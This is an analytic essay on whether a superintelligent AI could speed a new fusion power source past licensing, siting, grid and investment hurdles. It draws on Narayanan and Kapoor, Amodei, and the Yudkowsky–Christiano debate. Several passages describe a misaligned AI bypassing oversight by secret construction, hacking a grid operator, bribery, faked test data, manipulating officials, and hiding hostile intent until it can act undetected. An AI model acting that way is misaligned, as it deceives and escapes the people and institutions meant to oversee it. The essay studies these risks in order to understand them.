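# Could a superintelligent AI get its own inventions past political and institutional obstacles? The case of a new power source

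## The question and what it turns on

Many forecasters think that AI systems far more capable than people would need only a few years to invent technologies that would otherwise take people decades or longer. But an invention changes little until somebody builds it, and anyone who builds something large needs the consent of regulators, investors and local politicians. Some writers on AI expect this requirement to slow even a superintelligent AI to roughly the pace of ordinary politics. Others expect such an AI to overcome the requirement or avoid it. A new power source is a good test case because power plants are expensive, regulated and often unpopular with their neighbours, and because two American companies are now publicly seeking consent for the first commercial fusion plants.

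Superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, strategy and persuasion. Suppose a superintelligence gives its developers a design for a cheap fusion reactor, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Even if a plant built to that design would run as promised, the developers would not yet have any electricity to sell.

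### From the design to the grid

People outside the project would have little reason to trust the AI's claim that its invention works, so the first step is a prototype. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company, is building one called SPARC. Its target is a Q above 1, where Q is the ratio of the energy that the fusion reactions produce to the energy spent on heating the fuel. Only one machine in the world has passed that mark, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company's blog. SPARC will not supply electricity to homes. CFS's *Going to the grid* says that it should prove most of the core technology, and that electricity has to wait for a separate commercial plant, ARC. At this stage, the people who can say no are the prototype's funders and those who license its radioactive material.

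The commercial plant then needs its own safety licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), treats fusion machines as particle accelerators and spares them the stricter rules for fission reactors, which split heavy atoms. The regulator still grants a licence only after finding that the applicant's plans would protect public health and safety. It can also ask for more information and attach conditions case by case. In most of the country a state agency does this work, because 40 states have agreements to regulate most radioactive materials themselves, according to the National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). In June 2026 Washington State's health department issued two licences to Helion, a company building a fusion plant called Orion in the town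 of Malaga. Helion (2026) describes them as the first such licences for a fusion power plant anywhere.

A site also needs approval, and that decision is local. Helion says it had to go through a public comment period, a hearing before a county examiner, and the state's environmental review, and that it leases its land from a public utility. It also held more than ten public meetings. For ARC, the elected board of Chesterfield County, Virginia, could have refused a permit but approved one unanimously in September 2025, on the advice of its planning commission.

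A new power plant also needs investors, and any of them may decline. ARC will probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to a county official quoted in Virginia Business (2025). Governments sometimes provide part of the money. In October 2026 the US Department of Commerce signed letters of intent for up to $175 million to Helion and up to $85 million to CFS, for research on the semiconductors that switch very large currents. *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*, in the Spanish outlet OKDIARIO, reports Helion's statement that only foreign suppliers now make the switches it needs. A supplier can therefore delay a plant without having a vote on it. A missing permit can also delay construction. Helion put up its assembly building first, and needed state licences before it could go ahead with the generator building.

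A finished plant is of little use without a grid connection. Grid operators keep an interconnection queue, a list of power projects waiting for the operator's study and approval. PJM, which runs the largest wholesale electricity market in the world, shut its queue to new projects in 2022 to work through a backlog. Its first full round since then closed in April 2026 with 811 applications, and ARC was the only fusion plant among them, according to Nuclear News' *PJM queues a fusion project among 810 others* (2026). Helion deals with a county utility instead and was still working towards an agreement in June, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Helion secures new licenses from Washington* (2026) and World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026).

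Finally, somebody has to buy the power. Google has contracted for half of ARC's output, and the Italian energy company Eni is also a customer. Buyers can back out, and they can also be tied to an incumbent, meaning a firm or group that profits from the present arrangement and would lose from the new technology. Owners of coal and gas plants are the obvious incumbents. They have no formal role in the approvals, so they have to influence the people who do, by lobbying, objecting or going to court. Some cooperate instead. Dominion Energy, a large Virginia utility, helped CFS prepare its grid application.

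All this effort yields one plant, the first commercial one of its design. Such first-of-a-kind plants usually take longer and cost more to build than their successors. ARC's 400 megawatts would equal about 0.2% of PJM's present capacity. Whether cheap fusion changes an economy depends on diffusion, which is the spread of a working technology and the changes in firms, laws and habits that this requires. CFS hopes to build thousands of plants, and each will need a site, a buyer and a grid connection.

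### Which delays are in dispute

Some of this waiting would remain even if everyone agreed. Workers have to wind magnets and pour concrete, and a test machine has to run before it produces any results. A superintelligence might shorten these physical delays with better designs or robot labour, but the dispute is about institutional delay, meaning time spent on permission, agreement and organisational change rather than on design, testing and construction. A rough way to separate the two is to imagine that everyone with a say consents on the day they are asked, and see which waits remain.

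Physical and institutional obstacles can be hard to separate. Constellation, an American power company, wants to restart the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, in 2027. Nuclear News reports that PJM, the grid operator, may be unable to connect it until 2031. The reactor already exists, so the delay looks institutional, but part of it may be the time needed to build new lines and equipment. Safety testing also involves both kinds of obstacle. Physics determines how long a steel wall survives bombardment by neutrons, but a regulator chooses how many hours of testing to require, and might require fewer if it trusted the AI's calculations.

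A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed before a decision can take effect. George Tsebelis, the political scientist who defined the term in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (2009), meant it to cover collective bodies that agree by majority vote as well as individuals. The Chesterfield board was a veto player for ARC, and Washington's health department was one for Orion. An angry neighbour is not a veto player, but one with a lawyer can still delay a project for a long time. The number of veto players matters, and so does the order in which a developer has to approach them. CFS applied to PJM before SPARC had produced any results, because applying in parallel takes less time than applying in sequence. Developers can already do this without a superintelligence, which suggests that some of the easy time savings have already been made.

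### Four ways past an obstacle

To "overcome" an institutional obstacle can mean four quite different things, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

An AI could satisfy the requirement faster by writing a complete application in an afternoon, running every simulation that a grid operator might want and answering each query within minutes. The limit would then be how fast reviewers can work. They can speed up too. PJM already uses an AI tool to help review applications, and in October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finalised a rule that lets applicants for fission licences reuse test data from government demonstration projects. But FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency is losing experienced staff, and one of its commissioners told Congress in May that interns and fellows would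 replace them. The commission also says it will still review every application independently.

The AI can persuade the people who control an obstacle to approve the invention or change the rule. Fusion companies have already benefited from rule changes. In 2024 Congress wrote into law that radioactive material from fusion machines belongs in the same category as material from accelerators, and the Washington State legislature passed two acts that clarified how the state would permit fusion plants.

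A superintelligent AI can move to a place, or choose a design, where the obstacle does not apply. Tennessee adopted its own fusion rules in June 2026, before the federal ones were final, with a planned plant near Oak Ridge in mind. A developer who meets resistance elsewhere could go there. Choosing fusion over fission can also avoid obstacles, because the proposed federal rules for fusion are lighter. But those rules are for machines that share certain features, such as containing no fissile material and having reactions that stop without intervention if something goes wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission states that the rule is not intended for "speculative" technologies significantly different from those now under development. A reactor unlike anything human engineers have tried could fall outside the lighter rules because of its novelty, even if it were safer.

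Finally, the AI can ignore the obstacle. It could have a plant built in secret without a licence, break into a grid operator's computers, or seize what it needs by force.

Which of these four options are open to the AI depends on what it is trying to do. An aligned AI pursues what its developers and users intend, which includes respecting the law, so it can satisfy, persuade or move, but it cannot go ahead regardless. A misaligned AI does not, so it can do all four, and it can also cheat at the first three, for example by inventing test data or bribing an official. Even if no licensing office could physically stop a superintelligence, that would not affect how soon an aligned one could deliver cheap power. Likewise, a long list of required permits is poor evidence of how much an AI would be delayed if it did not intend to apply for them.

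### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

If an AI could turn its inventions into power plants, factories and weapons within months, it might gain more power than any government before people understood what was happening. Some people argue that slow institutions would give us more warning than that. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan holds that the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they are transformative, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of his talk at Harvard. In his slides, he lists changes to "institutions, laws, and norms" among the things that the spread of a technology can require. In an essay for a prize on AI forecasts, Klee makes a related argument about building AI itself. He notes that the United States authorised no new reactors between 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and 2012, and concludes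 that social barriers can delay a technology by 20 years or more.

The argument that slow institutions would give people time to react to a superintelligent AI is weaker than it looks. It applies only to an AI that goes through those institutions, and the AI that people most need time to react to might bypass them. Delay also helps only if it slows the AI more than it slows the people trying to contain it. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2019 to write rules that would cover fusion, and in August 2026 the commission was still finalising them. A government this slow to regulate reactors may be just as slow to respond to a dangerous AI.

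### Epoch AI's complaint

Most of this debate goes on without an estimate for any particular technology. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published in July 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that futurists have thought hard about how capable AI will become and hardly at all about how difficult specific technologies are to develop. Its example is a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop things like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very fast once they had automated AI research, but doubts that anyone has checked whether enough brilliant workers are all such inventions need.

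The institute proposes picking a technology, defining it concretely, and stating assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can operate. The next step is to estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. The institute can name only one public example, Damon Binder's work on energy production after human-level AI, which describes a minimal solar power system that robots could double in weeks. Estimates of explosive growth are more common. Explosive growth means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times today's rate. Epoch AI has made such estimates itself, but considers them a poor guide to when any given technology would arrive.

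One objection is that the future is too uncertain for the exercise. Epoch AI replies that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space. It concedes that it chose successful predictions and that the failed ones might look much worse. Another objection is that nobody can model a mind far more capable than their own. The reply is to work from a lower bound. If a billion AIs, each only as good as the top human experts, could build nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If someone doubts that the expert-level AIs could do this, the disagreement is at least about a specific claim.

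The complaint seems fair, and the fusion example shows that it applies more widely. In that example the AI has already supplied a sound design, and most of the remaining steps depend on somebody's consent, which Epoch AI's procedure does not mention. The procedure could include consent by listing who can block each technology. The lower bound is harder to apply to consent. In physics, extra ability does no harm, so a superintelligence can build whatever expert-level AIs can. But extra ability may make consent harder to get. A county board might accept a reactor from engineers whose reasoning its advisers can follow, and refuse a better one from a machine that frightens them.

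## The view that institutions would set the pace

Some writers think that faster invention would change the world only slowly, because invention takes up a small part of the time between an idea and its effects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a strong form of this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write about AI itself, comparing it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They do not discuss reactors that an AI might design, but most of their reasons concern what happens to a technology once it works, so those reasons should also apply to a new power source.

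### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text. Innovation turns the method into products, such as the AI code editor in Narayanan's slides. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the technology's spread through the economy. For fusion, the invention would be a sound reactor design and the product would be a plant like ARC. Adoption would be a buyer's contract, and diffusion would be the building of the next thousand plants.

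Narayanan and Kapoor see a speed limit at every stage. Researchers slow down invention by crowding around popular ideas. For decades, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. A superintelligence might not share this habit. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because the limits at later stages would remain.

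Innovation is slow when developers have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades. Nobody could safely put a huge fleet of unproven cars on public roads to collect the data sooner. Reactor designers would face the same problem if they had to learn by running reactors. A superintelligence could avoid it only to the extent that it could calculate a reactor's behaviour beforehand.

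Adoption and diffusion take time because people have to change their routines, so they can have a tool for a long time before they use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. This delay matters little for a power plant, though, because nobody has to learn anything to use electricity from a new source.

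Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee every condition in which a complicated model will be used. Their example is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which improved its test results but couldn't help it warn doctors before they began treatment.

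The sepsis case helps explain why a regulator might refuse to take a superintelligence's simulations on trust. An official who cannot follow a design cannot tell a sound simulation from one with a hidden error of this kind, and would be right to ask for physical tests. Some institutional delay would therefore remain even if every official were competent and well-meaning.

The essay's main historical precedent is the electrification of factories, as Paul A. David described it. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers, which took experiments in many industries.

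This precedent fits a new power source less well than it fits AI. Factory owners had to change how they used energy, whereas a fusion plant could replace a coal plant and send the same electricity over the same wires, with no change for customers. Reorganization would matter if power became cheap enough to make new industries viable, and those might well take decades to appear. But many new power stations could still be built during 40 years of disappointing productivity figures.

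Air traffic control, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their guide, is a closer match. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks have become obvious. They argue that people's habits change slowly but predictably, while the timing of reforms that many parties have to agree on is much less certain. Connecting new plants to a grid depends on that sort of agreement. However, they picked air traffic control because it is a bad case. To know how typical it is, one would need to count how often such institutions modernise and measure how long they take.

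They also doubt that AI will speed up the steps that cause the most delay. In legal services, for example, they find that competition is so strong that productivity gains from AI lead to an arms race with little benefit to society. Similarly, a developer might use AI to write a perfect permit application, but the neighbours could use it to prepare their objections the same day.

### Whether intelligence turns into power

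Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the premise of a superintelligence, because they consider the idea, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They see no useful sense in which an AI could be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. In their view, power is what matters, and they define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, despite having much the same bodies and brains, because they have better tools and knowledge.

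Narayanan and Kapoor therefore split the usual worry about AI into two steps. Growing capability may give an AI power, and a powerful AI may escape human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it will get power, so they work on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from getting power, using audits, monitoring and access rules that limit each program to what its task requires. An AI under such rules could have a perfect reactor design but no land, no money and no right to sign a contract.

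The distinction is useful, but it leaves open how hard it is to turn capability into power. A person with a valuable design can often find someone else to supply the land and money. To show that a very capable AI would have trouble doing the same, Narayanan and Kapoor would need evidence that it could not be much better than people at dealing with people. On this point, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance sets a limit and good forecasters are already close to it. They also predict that it will not do meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests.

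Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, objects that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans have reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that they always counted tools as part of human ability, and that better AI gives people better tools. That answer works only if those people have AI about as good as the system they are dealing with, and a county board facing the world's first superintelligence would not have it.

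Even if both predictions are right, the one about persuasion does not apply to the reactor. A board that approves a safe plant and gains cheap power for its county is not acting against its interests, and an honest AI would only have to convince it of something true. The only losers would be the incumbents, who have no formal vote.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their claim and decline to predict what comes after the fairly advanced AI they describe. In a footnote to the guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. In January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for the products of the AI company Anthropic, including its AI models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Writing code is only part of AI research, but their 2025 view now looks too confident.

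The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), finds significant flaws in the essay and thinks it is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which the writer admits to wanting too. That wish is a good reason to check the essay's evidence carefully, but it does not show that the essay is wrong about timing, which is what matters for the reactor.

### Whether AI would dissolve the institutions

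Narayanan and Kapoor assume there will still be institutions to wait for. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reportedly disagrees. He has called AI a "giant acid vat" that is dissolving society's mediating institutions, and he expects AI to act as government, not just work inside it. If he is right, a developer in ten years might apply to an AI for a licence and get an answer within the hour.

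Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue against this idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia. They regard AI as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples. All of them replace a complicated reality with a simple summary, such as a price, a census category or a grade of wheat. Every summary leaves something out, and the choice of what to leave out helps some people and hurts others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the owners of grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poor grain for the whole lot to qualify for a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to fight a system that looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to fight over AI's summaries too.

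In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an article in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell presents this as an addition to the normal-technology view. He thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences.

The essay's discussion of trade-offs is the part most relevant to a power plant. Some researchers have suggested that a single general AI system could take over the work of a bureaucracy and weigh competing goals without emotion. Farrell and Shalizi answer that no objective method exists for weighing goals that have no common unit. In the 1930s, the US Works Progress Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. An AI asked to balance such goals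 will produce an answer, but there is no general way to measure whether it is a good one. Licensing a reactor involves the same kind of choice, because it means weighing cheap power for a region against a small risk to the people who live nearby.

This argument does not depend on how clever the AI is, so it should hold for a superintelligence too. But it shows only that somebody has to choose, not that choosing takes long. The War Production Board had to choose in the middle of a war, and a legislature that wanted a reactor quickly could give the decision to one official with a deadline. Farrell and Shalizi make a good case that AI will not make politics disappear, but their case that politics will stay slow is weaker.

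Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI would let leaders make a bureaucracy move faster just by ordering it to. Senior officials in China judge provincial administrators by figures such as economic growth, and the administrators respond by manipulating the figures. If the senior officials relied on AI reports instead, their subordinates could slant the documents that the AI reads. This objection does depend on the AI's ability. Farrell and Shalizi have in mind today's language models and their near successors, and a superintelligence might catch most of the tricks that fool those models.

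### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows why a fixed delay matters so much. Suppose that a share *s* of a project's total time becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

In a hypothetical case, a new reactor design needs 10 years of research and then 12 years of institutional delay, leaving out construction. If an AI does the research a hundred times faster, that stage takes 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The whole project then takes 12.1 years instead of 22, a speedup of only 1.8 times.

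That result depends on the 12 years staying fixed, which is what opponents of this view deny. They think that a superintelligence would shorten the delay or avoid it, and then the answer changes a great deal:

| Research speed-up | Institutional delay | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 years | 13 years | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 12 years | 12.1 years | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 12 years | 12 years | 1.8 |
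| 100 times | 6 years | 6.1 years | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 1 year | 1.1 years | 20 |

Once research takes five weeks, speeding it up further can save at most five weeks, while halving the institutional delay saves six years. The formula therefore shows that the total time depends almost entirely on how far the AI can shorten that delay, but it cannot settle the dispute.

The delay could also grow from 12 years to 18 if an AI flooded a regulator with new designs, which would reduce the overall speed-up to 1.2. The benefit is also smaller when stages overlap, as with CFS's early grid application. If four of the 12 years had always run alongside the research, the project would originally have taken 18 years, and cutting it to 12 would be a speed-up of only 1.5.

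However, the formula describes a single project. Suppose the AI produced fifty designs in its first year and the reviewers could handle all of them at once. The first would still take about 12 years, but the other forty-nine would arrive at roughly the same time. A fixed delay postpones the inventions without reducing their number. The length of the delay is the most important factor in how much warning society would get, but it matters much less to how different the world will look in thirty years.

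### Amodei's milder version

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects institutions to slow AI's inventions for a while and then gradually give way. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because data or social factors set the pace.

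He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He borrows the idea from economics, where the value of an extra worker or machine depends on the situation. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, once a project has plenty of intelligence, something else will limit its progress.

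Amodei lists five things that might limit a superintelligent AI. Experiments, hardware and conversations with people all take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. The laws of physics set absolute limits. Humans also impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.

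He gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as examples of technologies that work but have had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fear. He does not estimate how much of nuclear power's trouble came from these causes and how much from cost. The difference matters because a superintelligence could lower the cost by inventing a cheaper reactor, but that would not reduce the fear. He also observes that people eventually adopt most new technologies when the choice is an individual one, and that the technologies that get stuck, including nuclear power, tend to need collective political decisions. He mentions energy technology among the things that might spread through poor countries by themselves, as mobile phones did. A large power plant is a poor candidate for that because, unlike a phone, it needs local government approval.

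Amodei thinks most of these limits loosen over time, though they never disappear completely, because people can use intelligence to find ways around them. In medicine, AI might improve the clinical trial system, help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or develop laboratory methods that make some trials unnecessary. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

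That forecast depends on how long approval takes. Amodei assumes about a year for each new drug from start to finish. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He argues that clinical trials are slow in large part because many drugs barely work and it takes a large trial to detect a small benefit, so more effective drugs should get through faster.

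It is not clear that a better reactor would win approval quickly. A few months of operation cannot show that a reactor will have a serious accident less than once in a million years, whereas a trial can show in that time that a vaccine prevents illness. The regulator has to rely on calculations, component tests and the record of similar machines, and a radically new design has no such record.

Amodei also assumes that the AI is aligned and so would not want to break laws, harm people or disrupt society. He sets aside the case of a misaligned AI as a question about risk. A misaligned AI could ignore many of the constraints that humans impose, but it would still have to wait for experiments to run and for concrete to set.

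### How tightly the limits bind

Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the worry that social factors would keep a smarter-than-human AI from adding much, though he doubts that either of them fully holds this view. Cowen's blog post about the essay, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), quotes the passage about marginal returns.

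That passage can support Cowen's worry better than Amodei's optimism. If consent is in short supply, each improvement in AI makes it scarcer relative to everything else, so institutions become a tighter constraint. In the invented reactor case, institutional delay made up 55% of the total time before the AI arrived and 99% afterwards. A developer in that position would gain almost nothing from an even smarter AI. Amodei has to answer that the AI can help produce consent or reduce the need for it. His example of new jurisdictions for clinical trials is one such answer, but some government would still have to agree to host the trials.

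Some critics think Amodei expects too little of AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter says Amodei seems to assume 5 to 10 years in which AIs are much faster than the smartest humans but only slightly smarter. The commenter sees no argument that progress would stop there and expects AIs that are radically smarter, faster and more numerous. The discussion also cites a footnote in which Amodei agrees that AI will probably help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit what the better AI can do.

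The footnote is convincing about experiments on living cells, which grow at the same rate however intelligent the scientist is. It is less convincing about people. Amodei suggests that greater intelligence greatly improves political skill. He imagines giving dissidents a superhumanly effective AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia and has written about how to rally people against a dictator. If an AI could help dissidents overcome a dictator's police, it should have little trouble winning approval from a county planning board. Either Amodei overrates what such an AI could do in politics, or he overstates the human constraints on his list.

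### What changed in Amodei's 2026 essays

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI, but he has become more worried about institutions. Axios reports that in the essay he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects AI to speed up work in fields such as medicine, energy and materials science, where he worries more about regulators holding back progress than about them missing important dangers.

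By his figures, a drug candidate typically spends 7 to 8 years in the American or European regulatory process. His earlier forecast had assumed that this would take one year in the age of powerful AI. He now writes that AI would jam or overload the system without reform. He wants agencies to decide in advance what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of slow experiments, and to create faster routes for treatments that work very well. He makes no specific proposals for energy.

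This brings him somewhat closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2024 he mostly described how intelligence would get around obstacles, but in 2026 he asks governments to remove some of them beforehand. This suggests that he does not expect AI to get past them alone, or at least not soon enough.

Amodei wants to create a new obstacle for AI models themselves by requiring outside testing of the most capable ones and letting the government block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He wants this partly because he does not expect slow institutions to protect anyone from a seizure of power. He writes of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world" and fears that a government, a company or some other group could use AI to get around democratic oversight, perhaps quickly or in secret.

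## The view that a capable enough AI would not need permission

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, expects a superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless its makers first learn how to align it. He agrees with the sceptics that bureaucracy is a serious obstacle for nearly every invention that arrives before such an AI, but disagrees with them about what happens once an AI can act without anyone's consent.

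He explained this in September 2021 to Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, whose essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) had argued that AI's effect on the world would build up over years. Much of the disagreement in the transcript of their online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is about what regulators would let an AI do.

### What Yudkowsky concedes to the sceptics

Yudkowsky's main example is vaccines. He says researchers can already design one in a day and the rest of the wait is "bureaucratic time", so an AI that designed it in an hour would save almost no time. He thinks the costs of aircraft and medical technology are also mainly regulatory. He says flawless machine translation would not let foreign workers across borders, because language is not the only barrier. He also expects that a company with an AI capable of ending the world could use the same technology to build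 a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

This goes on, he says, until an AI is "over the threshold to bypass bureaucracy". In his view, small amounts of cleverness fail in the economy, and only amounts large enough to get around the rules succeed. A 10% better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been as illegal as e-gold itself, but Bitcoin held off regulators long enough to become worth a trillion dollars.

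By this standard, a sound fusion design counts as only a small amount of cleverness. It might be very valuable, but the licensing office would handle it like any other application. An AI could shorten the wait by manipulating the officials, but Yudkowsky advises developers against building one that can. He calls human manipulation the most dangerous skill to give a system they hope to keep under control. Careful developers would leave that skill out, and their AI's reactor would take as long to license as anyone else's. So for an aligned AI, Yudkowsky's forecast is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

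He also thinks that any AI able to transform the world quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, would be capable enough to escape its makers' control if they had made a mistake in aligning it. That is plausible for transforming the world, but it seems too strong for introducing a single power source. Congress and Tennessee have already changed their fusion rules without superhuman persuasion. An AI somewhat better than the best human lobbyist might win more changes like these without being able to overthrow anybody.

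### Ordinary growth until a sudden end

In his essay, Christiano proposes judging how gradual the change will be by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In the exchange, Christiano puts present growth at 3% to 4%, which would double output in about 20 years. If the four-year doubling comes first, as he expects, people will live through several years of extraordinary growth before anything more extreme happens.

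Yudkowsky's main forecast is that economic growth stays at its usual rate and then everyone dies within seconds. He expects the most powerful technology in history to have no effect on GDP before then, which follows from what he concedes about institutions. GDP adds up the output of thousands of industries, each with its own regulators and habits, so an invention raises it much only after many of them adopt it. He therefore thinks world GDP tends to stay on its usual trend. An AI that builds a "nanosystem", meaning machinery on the scale of molecules, could depart from that trend without anything pushing it back.

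If Yudkowsky is right, slow institutions remove the warning they are usually thought to provide, because they keep AI's inventions out of everyday life until an AI stops asking for permission. Steady growth figures are therefore poor evidence against him. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict steady growth, so the figures are not evidence for one view over the other.

### Why he expects a threshold

Yudkowsky accepts that every technology has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started up at the University of Chicago, there was a pile of uranium that was almost a reactor. But he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect.

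Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement in AI could work like the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each neutron in the reactor leads on average to *k* new ones, so that after *n* rounds one neutron has become *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.999, then 1,000 neutrons will have almost died out after 10,000 rounds. If *k* is 1.001, they will have become about 22 million. Similarly, each improvement to an AI might lead to less than one further improvement of the same size below a certain level of ability, and to more than one above it.

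This supports a threshold but is weaker evidence about speed. When *k* is 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 rounds to double, which is quick only because each round is so short. A round of AI improvement might take minutes if the AI only has to edit its own code, or months if it has to train a new model on thousands of chips. The time left to react depends mostly on the length of a round, which cannot be inferred from the analogy with neutrons.

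He also thinks an AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities grew smoothly. For example, an AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it does will do nothing, to avoid being caught. A slightly more capable version that is certain it can hide everything will act. An official who judged the AI by its record of obedience would have no warning of the change.

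His third reason is the difference between chimpanzees and people. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology, but nothing like 10% of the human effect on the planet. Evolution cannot have added many genes in between, so he concludes that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of abilities at once. If so, an AI might gain the skills to design a reactor and to outwit a government at about the same time. But one evolutionary case shows only that such a jump is possible. Christiano doubts that AI research will repeat it, because researchers aim for usefulness all along.

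### Christiano's answers

Christiano expects AI to become useful gradually, in one field after another. At some point it will double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months. This also ends in very rapid change, but people experience the slower part first. He argues that if some AI could achieve runaway self-improvement in a day, a system that existed years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

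Part of his argument is about money. He says the Go program AlphaGo looked like a sudden leap because a large laboratory had taken over a problem from individual programmers. By the time AI can do most AI research, he expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars and found all the cheap improvements. Yudkowsky answers that inventors often succeed outside the places that get most of the money. The Wright brothers spent a tiny amount compared with what the world was spending on transport.

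When Yudkowsky asks what an AI boom could consist of in a heavily regulated economy, Christiano lists factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Christiano says some jurisdictions might refuse to build these things, but the whole world is unlikely to. Yudkowsky replies that the whole developed world rejects open borders, so governments can all make the same mistake without coordinating. That comparison seems too pessimistic for power plants, since even American states already differ in how they treat fusion.

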